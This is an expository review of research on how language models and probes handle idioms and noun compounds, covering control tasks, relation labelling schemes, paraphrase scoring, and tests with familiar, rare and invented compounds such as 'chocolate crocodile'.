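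A small network trained to tell idioms from literal phrases, using word2vec vectors for whole phrases, reached an F1 of 0.78 in Italian and 0.65 in English. When Senaldi and colleagues removed the most concrete literal phrases from the training data, making the two groups more alike, the F1 fell to 0.41 and 0.33, no better than random guessing. When they instead removed idioms that also have a common literal meaning, it fell only to 0.71 and 0.58. They concluded that the network had mostly learned to tell abstract phrases from concrete ones.

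Smaller training sets explain part of the drop. Levelling the concreteness cut the Italian training set from 140 phrases to 62 and the English one from 96 to about 31. The English F1 was 0.33 in all five runs, which is also the average F1 over both labels for a classifier that gives every phrase the same label. The network may have learned nothing from so few phrases.

The finding still matters for BERT's 91.3% on literality. BERT's vector for a word reflects the whole sentence, so a probe could recognise the non-literal use in "guilt trip" partly from the abstract words around it. Masking the compound would have shown how well a probe does from the rest of the sentence alone, but Shwartz and Dagan did this only for the two tasks about implicit meaning. The literal examples also came mostly from a different collection than the non-literal ones, so the probe may have learned to tell the collections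 apart. Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) found that both GloVe and BERT encode some information about idiomaticity in verbal expressions, but they also warn of limitations in their dataset.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a general check on what a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict these labels from the same vectors. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They called the difference between the real score and the control score the probe's selectivity. These are their results for predicting parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's first layer:

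| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (no hidden layer) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same, with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes do equally well on the real task, but the large one can memorise almost any labelling. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation, didn't help here. Shwartz and Dagan's classifier had 300 hidden units and dropout of 0.2. Hewitt and Liang consider probes with hundreds of units needlessly large, but they also found that probes trained on fewer examples can be more selective, which is an advantage for the six tasks.

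Control tasks are still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but they have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, so the best way to solve the control task is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% on a control task and so appeared to be the least selective one compared, although another comparison in the same study suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the vectors. A representation scores well if a probe can learn the labels easily from it, and the result depends less on the probe's settings.

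For the six tasks, a lexical split partly serves the purpose of a control task. A probe can't have memorised the random label of a word it never saw in training, so its control score on unseen words would be close to chance. The split stops a probe from scoring well by memorising the heads, verbs or adjectives that Shwartz and Dagan kept apart, but not from using cues in the other words.

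## Naming the relation between the nouns

To test whether a model can identify how two nouns are related, researchers compare its answer with a reference answer, which can be a label or a free paraphrase. A label puts the compound in a category from a fixed list, such as FROM for "olive oil" and FOR for "baby oil". A free paraphrase states the relation in the annotator's own words, such as "oil that people press from olives". Labels are easy to score, but someone must first decide which relations exist. Paraphrases need no list but are harder to score, because a program has to determine whether "oil pressed from olives" and "oil made out of olives" are the same answer.

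### Lists of relations

Linguists disagree about whether a complete list of relations is possible. As Lauer (1995) recounts in *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, Judith Levi argued in 1978 that compounds express only nine relations: CAUSE, HAVE, MAKE, USE, BE, IN, FOR, FROM and ABOUT. She added four labels for compounds whose head comes from a verb, like "truck driver". Pamela Downing had argued a year earlier, after a series of experiments, that no finite list could cover what people mean by compounds. One of her subjects defined "oil bowl" as the bowl that catches the engine oil during an oil change, which is far more specific than "bowl for oil".

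Lauer classified compounds by which of eight prepositions (of, for, in, at, on, from, with, about) gives the best paraphrase, instead of using abstract labels. A war story is a story about war, and reactor waste is waste from a reactor. Judging whether a paraphrase sounds right is a more concrete task than choosing between MAKE and BE. But prepositions don't match relations exactly. People say "a ride in the evening" but "a ride at night", although the relation is the same. "For" can express both the length of a "one month vacation" and the purpose of a "defense outpost".

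Lauer's program was the first statistical model for this problem. It used an encyclopedia of about 8 million words to estimate how often each noun occurs before and after each preposition. For "war story", it would combine how often "story" comes before "about" with how often "war" comes after it, do the same for the other seven prepositions, and choose the one with the highest result. On 282 compounds that Lauer labelled himself, the program was right 40% of the time. A version that grouped nouns into thesaurus categories was right 28% of the time, below the 33% that Lauer reported for always answering "of".

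Later lists differ mainly in how finely they divide the relations. Diarmuid Ó Séaghdha's 2007 list has six main ones (BE, HAVE, IN, ACTOR, INSTRUMENT and ABOUT). Tratz's 2011 list, which he used to label about 19,000 compounds, has 37 relations in 12 groups. The difference matters for pairs like "headache pills" and "fertility pills", which Hendrickx, Nakov and colleagues (2013) discuss in *SemEval-2013 Task 4*. Most lists label both as PURPOSE, although one is meant to stop a headache and the other to bring about fertility. Tratz's list could separate them, since it has one relation for opposing something ("fishing quota") and another for creating or providing it ("aid center"). Shwartz (2019) reproduces both examples in *A Systematic Comparison of English Noun Compound Representations*.

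A longer list of relations is harder to apply consistently. *Human and Automatic Interpretation of Romanian Noun Compounds* (2024) describes the trade-off: a short list misses distinctions that people draw easily, while a long one is hard for annotators to learn. It uses 16 relations adapted from Tratz's work, plus "none".

### One compound, several correct labels

Even with a well-chosen list, many compounds fit more than one label. Tratz's data labels "business zone" as a zone that contains businesses, but *Paraphrase to Explicate* (Shwartz and Dagan, 2018) points out that it is also a zone whose purpose is business. Levi's scheme puts "olive oil" under FROM, while a newer scheme describes it as oil composed of olives. A label can also be roughly right but misleading. *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?* (Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of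 "malaria mosquito", which is labelled CAUSE even though the mosquito only transmits the disease.

Many compounds allow more than one relation between their nouns. In a 2018 experiment that Shen and Baayen cite, people chose from 16 relations for each of 600 English compounds. They agreed unanimously on only two compounds, and the median number of different relations chosen per compound was more than five. *Enhanced Noun-Noun Compound Interpretation through Textual Enrichment* (Ye, Tu and Pustejovsky, 2025) reports second readings for 365 of 668 compounds, or 55%. For example, a trash bag can be a bag meant for trash or a bag with trash in it. A benchmark with one label per compound marks a model wrong if it gives the other reading.

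### Scoring free paraphrases

Paraphrases can record several readings of a compound. The main collection comes from SemEval-2013 Task 4, part of a series of competitions in which teams test their programs on the same data. Hendrickx and colleagues took 355 compounds from Ó Séaghdha's collection, 174 for training and 181 for testing. They paid crowd workers 10 cents per compound to write five paraphrases, each containing both nouns. Paraphrases of "work area" ranged from "area for work" to "an area cordoned off for persons responsible for work".

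The organisers' counts add up to 355 compounds and 12,471 paraphrases, slightly different from the 356 and 12,446 given in the previous section. Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, found 32 compounds in both the training and the test set, which leaves about 323 distinct compounds.

For each test compound, a program had to submit its own ranked list of paraphrases. The organisers ranked the human paraphrases by how many people had written them. The scoring program then compared the two lists as follows:

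1. It removed words like "a" and "the" and counted the matching words and word sequences in a submitted paraphrase and a human one. Words that only begin alike earned partial credit, so "cutting" and "cuts" scored (6/11)², or about 0.30.
2. It divided the total by the highest possible total for the longer of the two paraphrases, so that a perfect match scored 1.
3. It multiplied the result by 8/(8 + n), where n is the rank of the human paraphrase and the most popular one has rank 0.

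Suppose the human list for "air filter" starts with "filter for air", "filter of air" and "filter that cleans the air". A program that submits "filter for air" gets 1 point. "Filter that cleans the air" is more informative but gets only 8/10 = 0.8, because fewer people wrote it. "Filter purifying air" is also correct, but it shares only the two nouns with "filter for air", so it earns 2 of a possible 10 points for matching words and sequences, or 0.2. The scoring therefore favoured vague paraphrases over informative ones and penalised correct answers that used unexpected words.

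The organisers calculated two overall scores. One allowed each human paraphrase to match only a single submitted one, which rewarded programs for covering many of the human answers. The other let several submissions match the same human paraphrase, which rewarded only accuracy. They also scored a baseline that gave the same ten paraphrases for every compound, beginning with "of", "in" and "for" and ending with "used for" and "used in":

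| Program | One-to-one score | Many-to-one score |
|---|---|---|
| SFS | 23.1 | 17.9 |
| IIITH | 23.1 | 25.8 |
| MELODI, main entry | 13.0 | 54.8 |
| MELODI, second entry | 13.6 | 53.6 |
| Same ten paraphrases every time | 13.8 | 40.6 |

None of the programs beat the fixed list on both scores. MELODI got the best many-to-one score, using only features of the head noun to choose its answers. Such a program cannot tell olive oil from baby oil, so a high score on this measure is little evidence that a program understands the relation.

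Some of the human paraphrases were also poor, because the organisers checked their form but not whether they made sense. One paraphrase of "rubber glove" was about getting away from rubber, perhaps because a worker had read "rubber" as "robber". Coil and Shwartz removed errors like this, along with generic answers such as "drawing of chalk", the duplicated compounds and compounds with no correct paraphrase. They cut 1,960 of the 4,256 training paraphrases and 5,066 of the 8,190 test paraphrases in their copy of the data. On the cleaned set, human judges accepted nearly all of GPT-3's paraphrases (see the next section). Shwartz and Dagan's yes-or-no relation task used the original, uncleaned paraphrases.

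### Inference and labels in Chinese

*Large Language Models Put to the Test on Chinese Noun Compounds* (Qiu, Chersoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the same seven language models in two ways. One was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If an athlete has a stainless steel lunch box, it follows that the box is made of stainless steel. If a janitor ate chocolate cake, the statement that the cake contained no chocolate is a contradiction. The 3,740 sentence pairs came from an earlier study, which generated them by filling 66 templates with 625 compounds.

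For the other test, Qiu and colleagues extracted 2,083 compounds from the *People's Daily*, a Chinese newspaper. Three graduate students in Chinese linguistics gave each compound one or more labels from Levi's nine relations, AND (as in "wind and rain"), OR and OTHER. The answer key contains the relation that at least two of them chose. All three agreed on 458 compounds and two agreed on another 1,056. Qiu and colleagues discarded the remaining 569, leaving 1,514. The models received a short definition of each label and had to list the likely ones, most likely first.

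In the table below, the last row shows the score for always giving the most common answers. Qiu and colleagues don't report this baseline, but it can be calculated from their label counts. The other scores are theirs, all in percent:

| Model | Inference, no examples | Inference, three examples | Correct label first | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Alpaca 7B | 71.4 | 52.1 | 2.0 | 18.5 |
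| Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 64.7 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 56.0 | 63.8 | 9.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.9 | 76.5 | 13.3 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.3 | 80.4 | 8.2 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 71.0 | 74.6 | 23.4 | 60.7 |
| Qwen-plus | 76.7 | 79.0 | 36.1 | 73.3 |
| Most common answers | 41.8 | 41.8 | 28.4 | 82.0 |

On the inference test, a Chinese version of RoBERTa that had trained on 50,000 other sentence pairs scored 72.9%, and a similar BERT scored 57.7%. With no examples, only the two newer Qwen models beat RoBERTa. With three examples, all three larger models did. (One figure in the table must be wrong, since Qwen 7B can't have the correct label in its top five less often than in first place.)

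### The missing baseline

Qiu and colleagues compare the label scores only with random guessing, which would be right 8.3% of the time. But FOR is the correct answer for 430 of the 1,514 compounds, so a program that always answers FOR scores 28.4%. Only Qwen-plus does better, by about 8 points. With this many compounds, its score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the lead isn't due to chance.

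The five most common labels (FOR, ABOUT, IN, HAVE and MAKE) cover 1,242 of the compounds, so listing them every time gives a top-five score of 82.0%, higher than any of the models. A fixed list was also hard to beat in the 2013 competition. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which were given no solved examples to show that FOR was common. They were also asked to list only likely labels, and a short list has fewer chances of containing the right one.

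GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that a model can have some knowledge of these relations despite a low score. Its first choice was right no more often than a random guess, but the correct label was in its top five 69% of the time, compared with about 42% for five random labels. It may often have ranked another defensible label first.

The annotators had the same difficulty. Qiu and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two annotators shared by the number of different labels they used between them, and the average was 0.412. Each annotator chose 2.1 labels per compound on average, so a typical pair shared little more than one. The study has no human reference score, but the agreement counts give a rough upper limit. All three annotators match the key on 458 compounds and two of the three match it on 1,056, so the average annotator matches it about 77% of the time. This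 estimate is high because the annotators' own votes determined the key and they could choose several labels. If people would score 77%, Qwen-plus has covered about a sixth of the distance from the baseline to the human score.

### The same knowledge in two formats

The same models performed very differently on the two tests. GPT-4o-mini was the best at inference but no better than chance at choosing a label. Knowing that a chocolate cake contains chocolate is enough to spot the contradiction about the janitor's cake, but that knowledge could fit the labels MAKE, HAVE or USE, and only one of these counts as correct. The inference test also states the relation in plain words, so the model only has to accept or reject it.

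This comparison is limited partly because the tests use different compounds. The inference pairs come from everyday goods and services, while the labelled compounds come from a newspaper and probably include more abstract ones. The inference test also has three possible answers, while the labelling test has twelve, and sentences built from templates may contain clues unrelated to the compound. The models were dated when the study came out, and Qiu and colleagues say they did not have time to test newer ones such as GPT-5.

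English experiments provide a better comparison because they keep the compounds the same. Rambelli and colleagues turned nine relations into sentence templates, such as "a bag that contains trash", and applied them to the 668 compounds that Ye and colleagues later used. In one version of the test, they measured which of the nine sentences a model assigned the highest probability. The best model scored 44.8%. Always choosing purpose, the correct relation for 270 of the compounds, would score 40.4%. Only three of the six newer models did better than that. In another version, the model saw all nine descriptions and chose one. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 42.8% on the first version and 59% on the second.

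Ye and colleagues kept the multiple-choice format but had a language model, OpenAI's o3, rewrite each description with a more specific verb, so that "a class that is about art" became "a class that teaches art". Without any solved examples, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 70.8% for Mistral and from 69.6% to 74.4% for GPT-4o. Llama 2 rose from 12.7% to 24.7%, still well below the 40.4% for always choosing purpose. Some of the gain may come from fluency, because a specific verb is easy to find for the correct relation and may sound forced for a wrong one. But the models had not changed, so at least some of their earlier errors were due to the wording of the options.

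For compounds with two readings, Ye and colleagues also added a sentence that pointed to one of them, such as "He tied the trash bag and left it at the curb." Given these sentences but no solved examples, GPT-4o chose the right relation for 74.9% of 1,033 readings.

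## Paraphrasing familiar and invented compounds

A model that picks the right relation for "trash bag" may have inferred it from "trash" and "bag", or it may be repeating explanations of the phrase from its training text. Scores on familiar compounds don't show which. "Chocolate crocodile" is a better test of inference because few texts mention one and hardly any explain it. A reader has to work out that it is probably a crocodile-shaped piece of chocolate, perhaps by thinking of a chocolate bunny.

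People can interpret invented compounds, but it takes some effort. Coil and Shwartz review experiments in which most people took a "cactus fish" to be a spiky fish rather than a green one, since spikes are more typical of cacti. In 2012 Louise Connell and Dermot Lynott gave people 27 novel compounds. Participants quickly judged whether a compound made sense, apparently by checking whether the two nouns belong to related topics, but they took longer to think of a meaning. Shen and Baayen describe a theory that readers start from the relation the modifier most often has in compounds they already know. They also cite a 2020 study by Martin Schäfer and Melanie Bell, in which interpretations varied more when the head had many different senses in existing compounds.

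### GPT-3 on familiar compounds

Coil and Shwartz started from the familiar compounds of the 2013 competition. They removed faulty and generic paraphrases, added new ones by replacing verbs with WordNet synonyms and merging existing paraphrases, and checked the results by hand. For example, they merged "train powered by steam" and "train that operates using steam" into "train operated by steam". The resulting dataset has 160 compounds for training, 28 for validation and 110 for testing, with about 44 paraphrases for each test compound.

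They also dropped the competition's ranking by popularity, because the most informative paraphrase is often one that only one person thought of. In their version, a model writes as many paraphrases of a compound as the key contains. The scoring program compares each one with the most similar paraphrase in the key and averages the results. It measures similarity with METEOR and ROUGE-L, which count matching words, and with BERTScore, which compares BERT vectors. Crowd workers then judged a sample that mixed five paraphrases from each model, and a paraphrase counted as correct if at least two of three workers accepted it.

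Coil and Shwartz compared T5, a model that they trained on the cleaned data, with GPT-3, which saw only ten solved examples in its prompt. All scores are out of 100:

| Model | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 69.81 | 65.96 | 95.31 | 65.35 |
| GPT-3 | 56.27 | 47.31 | 91.94 | 95.64 |

The automatic measures ranked the models in the wrong order. T5 had learned the style of the reference paraphrases, which usually start with the head and end with the modifier, so it described "reflex action" as "action performed to perform reflexes". GPT-3 wrote "a sudden, involuntary response to a stimulus", which is a good definition but shares no noun with the reference paraphrases. The 2013 scoring had a more severe form of the same fault.

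GPT-3's definition of "reflex action" also leaves out how the two nouns are related, as does its paraphrase of "grief process" as "process of grieving or mourning". A worker asked only whether a paraphrase is acceptable would probably accept both, so the 95.64% measures how often GPT-3 gets a compound's meaning right more than how often it states the relation between the nouns.

### Chocolate crocodile

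For the harder test, Coil and Shwartz wanted compounds that were easy to understand but rare on the web. They started from noun pairs that appear in Google's collection of digitised books only after 2000 and took the 500 that were rarest in C4, a large collection of web text. They removed names, misspellings and fragments of longer phrases, and kept the 83 for which they could think of a meaning themselves. Another 22, each occurring at most 250 times in C4, came from old tweets. Some of the 105 compounds are therefore rare but not new, and may have been in GPT-3's training data.

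GPT-3 again had ten solved examples, all familiar compounds. Crowd workers also wrote paraphrases, and crowd workers separately judged which paraphrases were correct. GPT-3 scored 83.81% and the crowd workers scored 73.33%.

The evidence is thin for Coil and Shwartz's claim that GPT-3 did significantly better than people. If there was one paraphrase per compound from each source, the two percentages correspond to 88 and 77 correct answers, and the 10.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. The human score also probably understates what people can do. Workers earned 12 cents per compound, which encourages speed over quality, and the judges rejected a fair number of human paraphrases that Coil and Shwartz found reasonable. The test does show that GPT-3 could interpret most of these compounds, though it did worse on them than on the familiar ones.

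Some of its errors were strange. One of its answers for "chocolate crocodile" was "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", which doesn't mention chocolate.

### How much of the wording is on the web

That answer reads like a stock description of crocodiles. To find out how often GPT-3 was repeating such text, Coil and Shwartz split its paraphrases into sequences of three, four and five words and looked each one up in C4, a substitute for GPT-3's training text, which OpenAI has not published. Between 34% and 94% of the sequences occurred in C4, depending on their length, the test set and whether the paraphrase was correct.

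For familiar compounds, correct paraphrases shared more wording with C4 than incorrect ones did. For rare and novel compounds, correct paraphrases shared less, and their word sequences tended not to occur in C4 at all. This makes sense if GPT-3 sometimes repeats definitions, since the web has a definition of "reflex action" but none of "chocolate crocodile".

Coil and Shwartz conclude that GPT-3's success comes largely from copying definitions or parts of them. Their figures support this only weakly:

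- Of the sequences found in C4, 97% came from correct paraphrases for familiar compounds and 80% for novel ones. But about 96% and 84% of all paraphrases were correct, so knowing that a sequence occurs on the web says little about whether the paraphrase is right.
- A sequence like "that is made of" occurs on the web whether or not anyone has copied a definition. A comparison with the wording of the human paraphrases would have shown how much overlap to expect from ordinary English, but they measured only GPT-3's.
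- The novel compounds point away from copying, because the correct paraphrases there are the ones with little overlap.

Recall probably explains part of the 12-point gap between familiar and novel compounds, but the other 84% is hard to explain without some ability to generalise from similar phrases.

### The weak result of 2019

Shwartz and Dagan (2019) tested six representations on paraphrases from the same 2013 collection, and none was clearly better than guessing. They expected that better word prediction alone would not close the gap with people. But GPT-3 learned mostly by predicting words, in far more text, and almost all of its paraphrases of the familiar compounds were acceptable. The 2019 result therefore doesn't show a general limit on what models can learn about compounds from text.

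The 54% and 96% results are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. The probes had to accept or reject paraphrases written by someone else, including wrong ones that sound natural, while GPT-3 could write the paraphrase it was most confident in. Judging a given paraphrase can be harder than writing one. Ye and colleagues name vague descriptions of the relations as a weakness of multiple-choice tests, and a model that writes its own paraphrase doesn't have to deal with them.

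The 2019 task also used the collection before Coil and Shwartz cleaned it. Faulty items must have lowered the probes' scores somewhat, but they can't explain the whole gap, since people did far better on the same items. *Revisiting a Pain in the Neck* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since included compound interpretation in a larger suite for newer models.

### Stew skillets and swamp squashes

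A model may paraphrase a new compound acceptably by using what it has learned about the particular words. GPT-3's training text included a great deal about skillets, so it could paraphrase "stew skillet" as a skillet for cooking stew without having any general rule about tools. Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, investigated whether its answers followed such a rule.

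The rule comes from experiments that Beth Levin and colleagues published in 2019. People tend to interpret a new compound for an artifact, such as "stew skillet", through an event in which someone makes or uses the thing. For a natural kind, such as "swamp squash", they tend to interpret the modifier as an essential property, such as where the plant grows. Levin and colleagues collected 798 explanations of 38 novel compounds and excluded 141 of them (17.67%), mostly because they didn't treat the compound as a kind of its second noun, as a stew skillet is a kind of skillet.

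In their first experiment, Li and colleagues gave the same 38 compounds to GPT-3. They used three prompts, one of which included three human explanations of other compounds, and four settings of the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. The three researchers labelled all 456 answers by type of relation without seeing which prompt produced them. They then compared how often each type occurred in GPT-3's answers and in the human ones, separately for each combination of artifact and natural kind, and averaged the correlations. The highest average was 0.93, using the prompt with human explanations.

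Each correlation seems to be calculated from only a few percentages, so a model that usually gets the most common type right will score high. The claim that GPT-3 gave fewer unusable answers than people holds mainly for the prompt with examples, where Li and colleagues excluded at most 5.26% of its answers. With the barest prompt they excluded 29% to 37%, well above the human rate.

GPT-3 might have seen the human data in training, so the second experiment used new compounds that share no words with the first set and cover a wider range of relations. The results were much the same.

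### Compounds made of nonsense words

The third experiment took away the familiar words. Li and colleagues used two random strings, "gmtomflxri" and "putrlv", and defined them in the prompt. A typical prompt worked like this:

1. It defined "strawberry", "cookie" and "strawberry cookie".
2. It defined "gmtomflxri" as a tropical yellow fruit and "putrlv" as a piece of furniture.
3. It ended with "A gmtomflxri putrlv is", for GPT-3 to complete.

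The definitions are of "banana" and "table", so a good answer would describe some kind of banana table. Li and colleagues built 64 such compounds from four familiar ones ("strawberry cookie", "kitchen knife", "tree frog" and "coffee bean"). They varied whether each new word named an artifact or a natural kind and how close it was in meaning to the original.

GPT-3 did much worse. Even at the best temperature, about a third of its answers were unusable. About 30% of these got the head and modifier the wrong way round, for instance by describing a banana table as a banana. Others simply joined the two definitions together or repeated the example from the prompt. The usable answers divided up as follows (in percent):

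| Head | Modifier | Making or use | Perceptible quality | Environment | Other | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Artifact | 35.1 | 8.1 | 56.8 | 0 | 37 |
| Artifact | Natural kind | 46.9 | 0 | 53.1 | 0 | 32 |
| Natural kind | Artifact | 73.9 | 17.4 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 46 |
| Natural kind | Natural kind | 33.3 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 28.2 | 39 |

If GPT-3 had been following the rule, it would have given "making or use" answers most often for artifact heads. Overall, 41% of its answers for artifact heads were of this type, compared with 55% for natural kinds. The average correlation with the human data fell from 0.93 to 0.105. Li and colleagues found no convincing evidence that GPT-3 was reasoning from the concepts of artifact and natural kind, and conclude that it may have relied on how particular words are used.

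The experiment has weaknesses that make its negative result less decisive. Every prompt included a solved example, "tree frog", which is named for where the frog lives. GPT-3 may have copied that relation, which would distort the table even if it understood the definitions. The human figures also come from Levin and colleagues' compounds of real words. People were not tested on invented compounds such as "gmtomflxri putrlv", and some might also have confused the head and the modifier. The reversals are still the most revealing errors, because English noun order determines which noun is the head, whatever the nouns mean. Li and colleagues suggest testing how well a model understands this with reversed pairs such as "duck potato" and "potato duck".

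### From glove box to glove container

Rambelli and colleagues first measured how well models understood existing compounds, then changed one word at a time, replacing it with another real word. They tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral), using both a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

Comparing the probabilities of the nine possible descriptions showed that some relations were much easier for the models than others. The models were almost perfect on composition ("a bag that is composed of plastic") and on producers ("a company that produces food"). They often failed on purpose ("a group intended for research"), topic ("a class that is about art") and products of the modifier ("a loan that a bank produces"). Compounds for concrete things were easier, and the product and topic compounds had the lowest average concreteness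 ratings. The templates may explain some of the errors, since nobody would naturally describe a bank loan as a loan that a bank produces.

Results on a second collection support this suspicion. Rambelli and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test on 250 compounds from earlier work by Preslav Nakov, using the verbs that people had most often chosen to describe each relation. Mistral scored 80% with one solved example, compared with 59% on the first set. Always giving the most common relation would score 17% on Nakov's set and 40% on the first. But the compounds and relations also differ between the sets, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wording alone.

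To make new compounds, Rambelli and colleagues replaced one noun with a more general term from WordNet. "Apple orchard" became "pome orchard" (a pome is a fruit like an apple or pear) and "apple parcel", in the sense of a parcel of land. They kept only combinations that they found meaningful and that occurred fewer than 30 times in a very large web corpus. The results cover four relations and fit a total of 64 compounds of each kind. The table shows accuracy in percent, with one and with three solved examples in the prompt:

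| Model | Familiar compounds | New modifier, same head | New head, same modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, one example | 41 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2, three examples | 18 | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Mistral, one example | 59 | 57.8 | 46.9 |
| Mistral, three examples | 56 | 53.1 | 30 |
| Falcon, one example | 15 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Falcon, three examples | 14 | 6.3 | 4.7 |

Rambelli and colleagues see serious limitations in how the models generalise. This fits Llama 2 with one example, but Falcon had already done badly on familiar compounds, and Mistral did almost as well on invented compounds that kept the original head. With three examples, Mistral did clearly worse when the head was new. It interpreted "equipment box", made from "glove box", as expected, but took "glove container" to be a container intended for gloves, while the answer key gave a container that contains gloves.

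Most English speakers would probably accept Mistral's answer. In the answer key, a new compound must have the same relation as the compound it came from. Rambelli and colleagues did not check this assumption with human judges, though they acknowledge that one compound can have several acceptable relations. "Apple parcel" is a worse case, because someone who doesn't know it came from "apple orchard" would more likely think of a package of apples. So the test measures both whether a model carries over a relation and whether it guesses which compound the researchers had in mind.

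In *How analogy drives language comprehension*, two members of the team, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2025), later gave 126 familiar and 126 novel compounds to 24 native speakers of English and 34 Italian high-school students. The novel compounds again had a more general modifier, such as "nutrient bowl" for "rice bowl". Native speakers mostly agreed with each other, while the students' answers varied. For opaque compounds, native speakers tended to choose purpose, reading "product jug" as a jug intended for products, while the students preferred literal readings, such as a jug composed of products. Mistral's tendency to answer "intended for" is therefore close to how native speakers interpret opaque compounds.

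The same study tested Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its choices resembled those of native speakers on familiar compounds and those of the students on novel ones, as one would expect if it recalled the meanings of familiar compounds and composed those of novel ones. The pattern did not always hold, though: for "peanut butter" it chose "composed of", as the students did, while native speakers preferred "contains". It also gave the same answer in three runs only 74.2% of the time. It interpreted "container phone" as a phone that uses a container, reasoning from "voice mail" and "measuring cup", two compounds in its instructions.

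### Other invented phrases, and knowing when there is no meaning

Results on German are more favourable. Brunner and Pohle (2025), in *ChatGPT, what is a 'Glasanwalt'?*, asked GPT-4o to interpret invented compounds such as the one in their title, literally "glass lawyer". They chose nouns that each have a typical pattern of interpretation. GPT-4o performed very well and usually followed one of these patterns, more often the head's than the modifier's. That fits Mistral's better results when the head stayed the same, but it conflicts with the theory that the modifier suggests the relation between the two nouns.

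Vectors give a weaker signal than written answers. *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models* (Ciapparelli, Zarbo and Marelli, 2025) replaced compounds with paraphrases, such as "snowman" with "man made of snow", and measured how much the vectors from BERT and Llama 2 changed. The vectors changed less when people found the paraphrase more plausible. The effect was much weaker for novel compounds, and older static models did better. This is less surprising given *Understanding Karma Police*, where vectors composed from the two nouns predicted how plausible people find compounds, including many absent from the training text.

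Invented compounds are easy to produce in bulk, but reference answers for them are not. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) uses 10,000 random combinations of existing constituents, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut", and assumes without human ratings that they are fairly transparent. "Zoodough" could be dough used in a zoo, but the meaning of "hemnut" is hard to guess.

A good interpreter should sometimes answer that a phrase has no clear meaning, but the tests by Coil and Shwartz and by Rambelli and colleagues never call for that answer. *The Two Word Test* (Riccardi and Desai, 2023) has models judge whether a noun pair makes sense. According to a member of the research group in the Sun Journal, the researchers took 1,789 pairs that people had already rated and dropped those with middling ratings. People rated "cake apple" about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, while every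 model tested rated it between 2 and 4. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did better when they had to answer only yes or no, but still did much worse than people.

The article calls the models too creative. That creativity could explain some of GPT-3's success with rare compounds, since every item had a meaning to find. But the answer key is also biased toward familiar compounds. "Ball beach" has no accepted meaning, though it could mean a beach covered with balls. By the same standard, people might rate "chocolate crocodile" low, although most could say what it is.

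Understanding a new combination also means inferring properties that its words don't have separately. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) study such properties in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*. An apple on a toothpick, for example, is still red but also unstable, which is typical of neither apples nor toothpicks. The researchers collected 12,315 phrase-property pairs, mostly from comparisons in ordinary text, and left out common expressions that a model could have memorised. The words in their phrases occur together about half as often as chance would predict, compared with about 55 times as often as chance for those in an established list of concepts. In one task, a model receives a noun and a property and must use the noun in a new phrase that has the property. For "apple" and "rare", "blue apple" would be a good answer, since neither word implies rarity. Even OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled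 with this and often chose a word that already had the property.

For adjectives, there is some direct evidence that models do more than imitate similar phrases. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) concerns questions such as whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. On phrases that never occur in a large corpus, a program that answered by analogy with known phrases did worse than the best language model. The study concludes that the language model must be combining the meanings of the two words in some way.

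### Newer models and newer words

The models in these compound tests, including GPT-3, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, have since been replaced by newer ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current systems handle invented compounds such as "chocolate crocodile". The closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of new expression, and it is mixed.

When the prompt explains an invented expression, models can often use it. In *Dancing with Deer* (2025), GPT-4o correctly interpreted all ten expressions that one of the researchers had made up, including "to wink at Pringles". Ten items are too few to rule out luck, and a larger test was harder. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multiword Expressions in Multilingual and Code-Switched Contexts* (2025) reports that the best model, GPT-4, reached an F1 of 0.64 on made-up expressions with definitions.

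*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), like the study by Li and colleagues, tests whether models apply general patterns to words they have never seen. Larger models worked out from context whether a made-up noun was something like a substance or a container, much as people do. However, they did not extend a subtler pattern to made-up adjectives. English speakers say "the child is asleep" but avoid "the asleep child", and models had learned this only for familiar adjectives like "asleep". People extended the pattern to made-up adjectives, though less strongly than for real ones.

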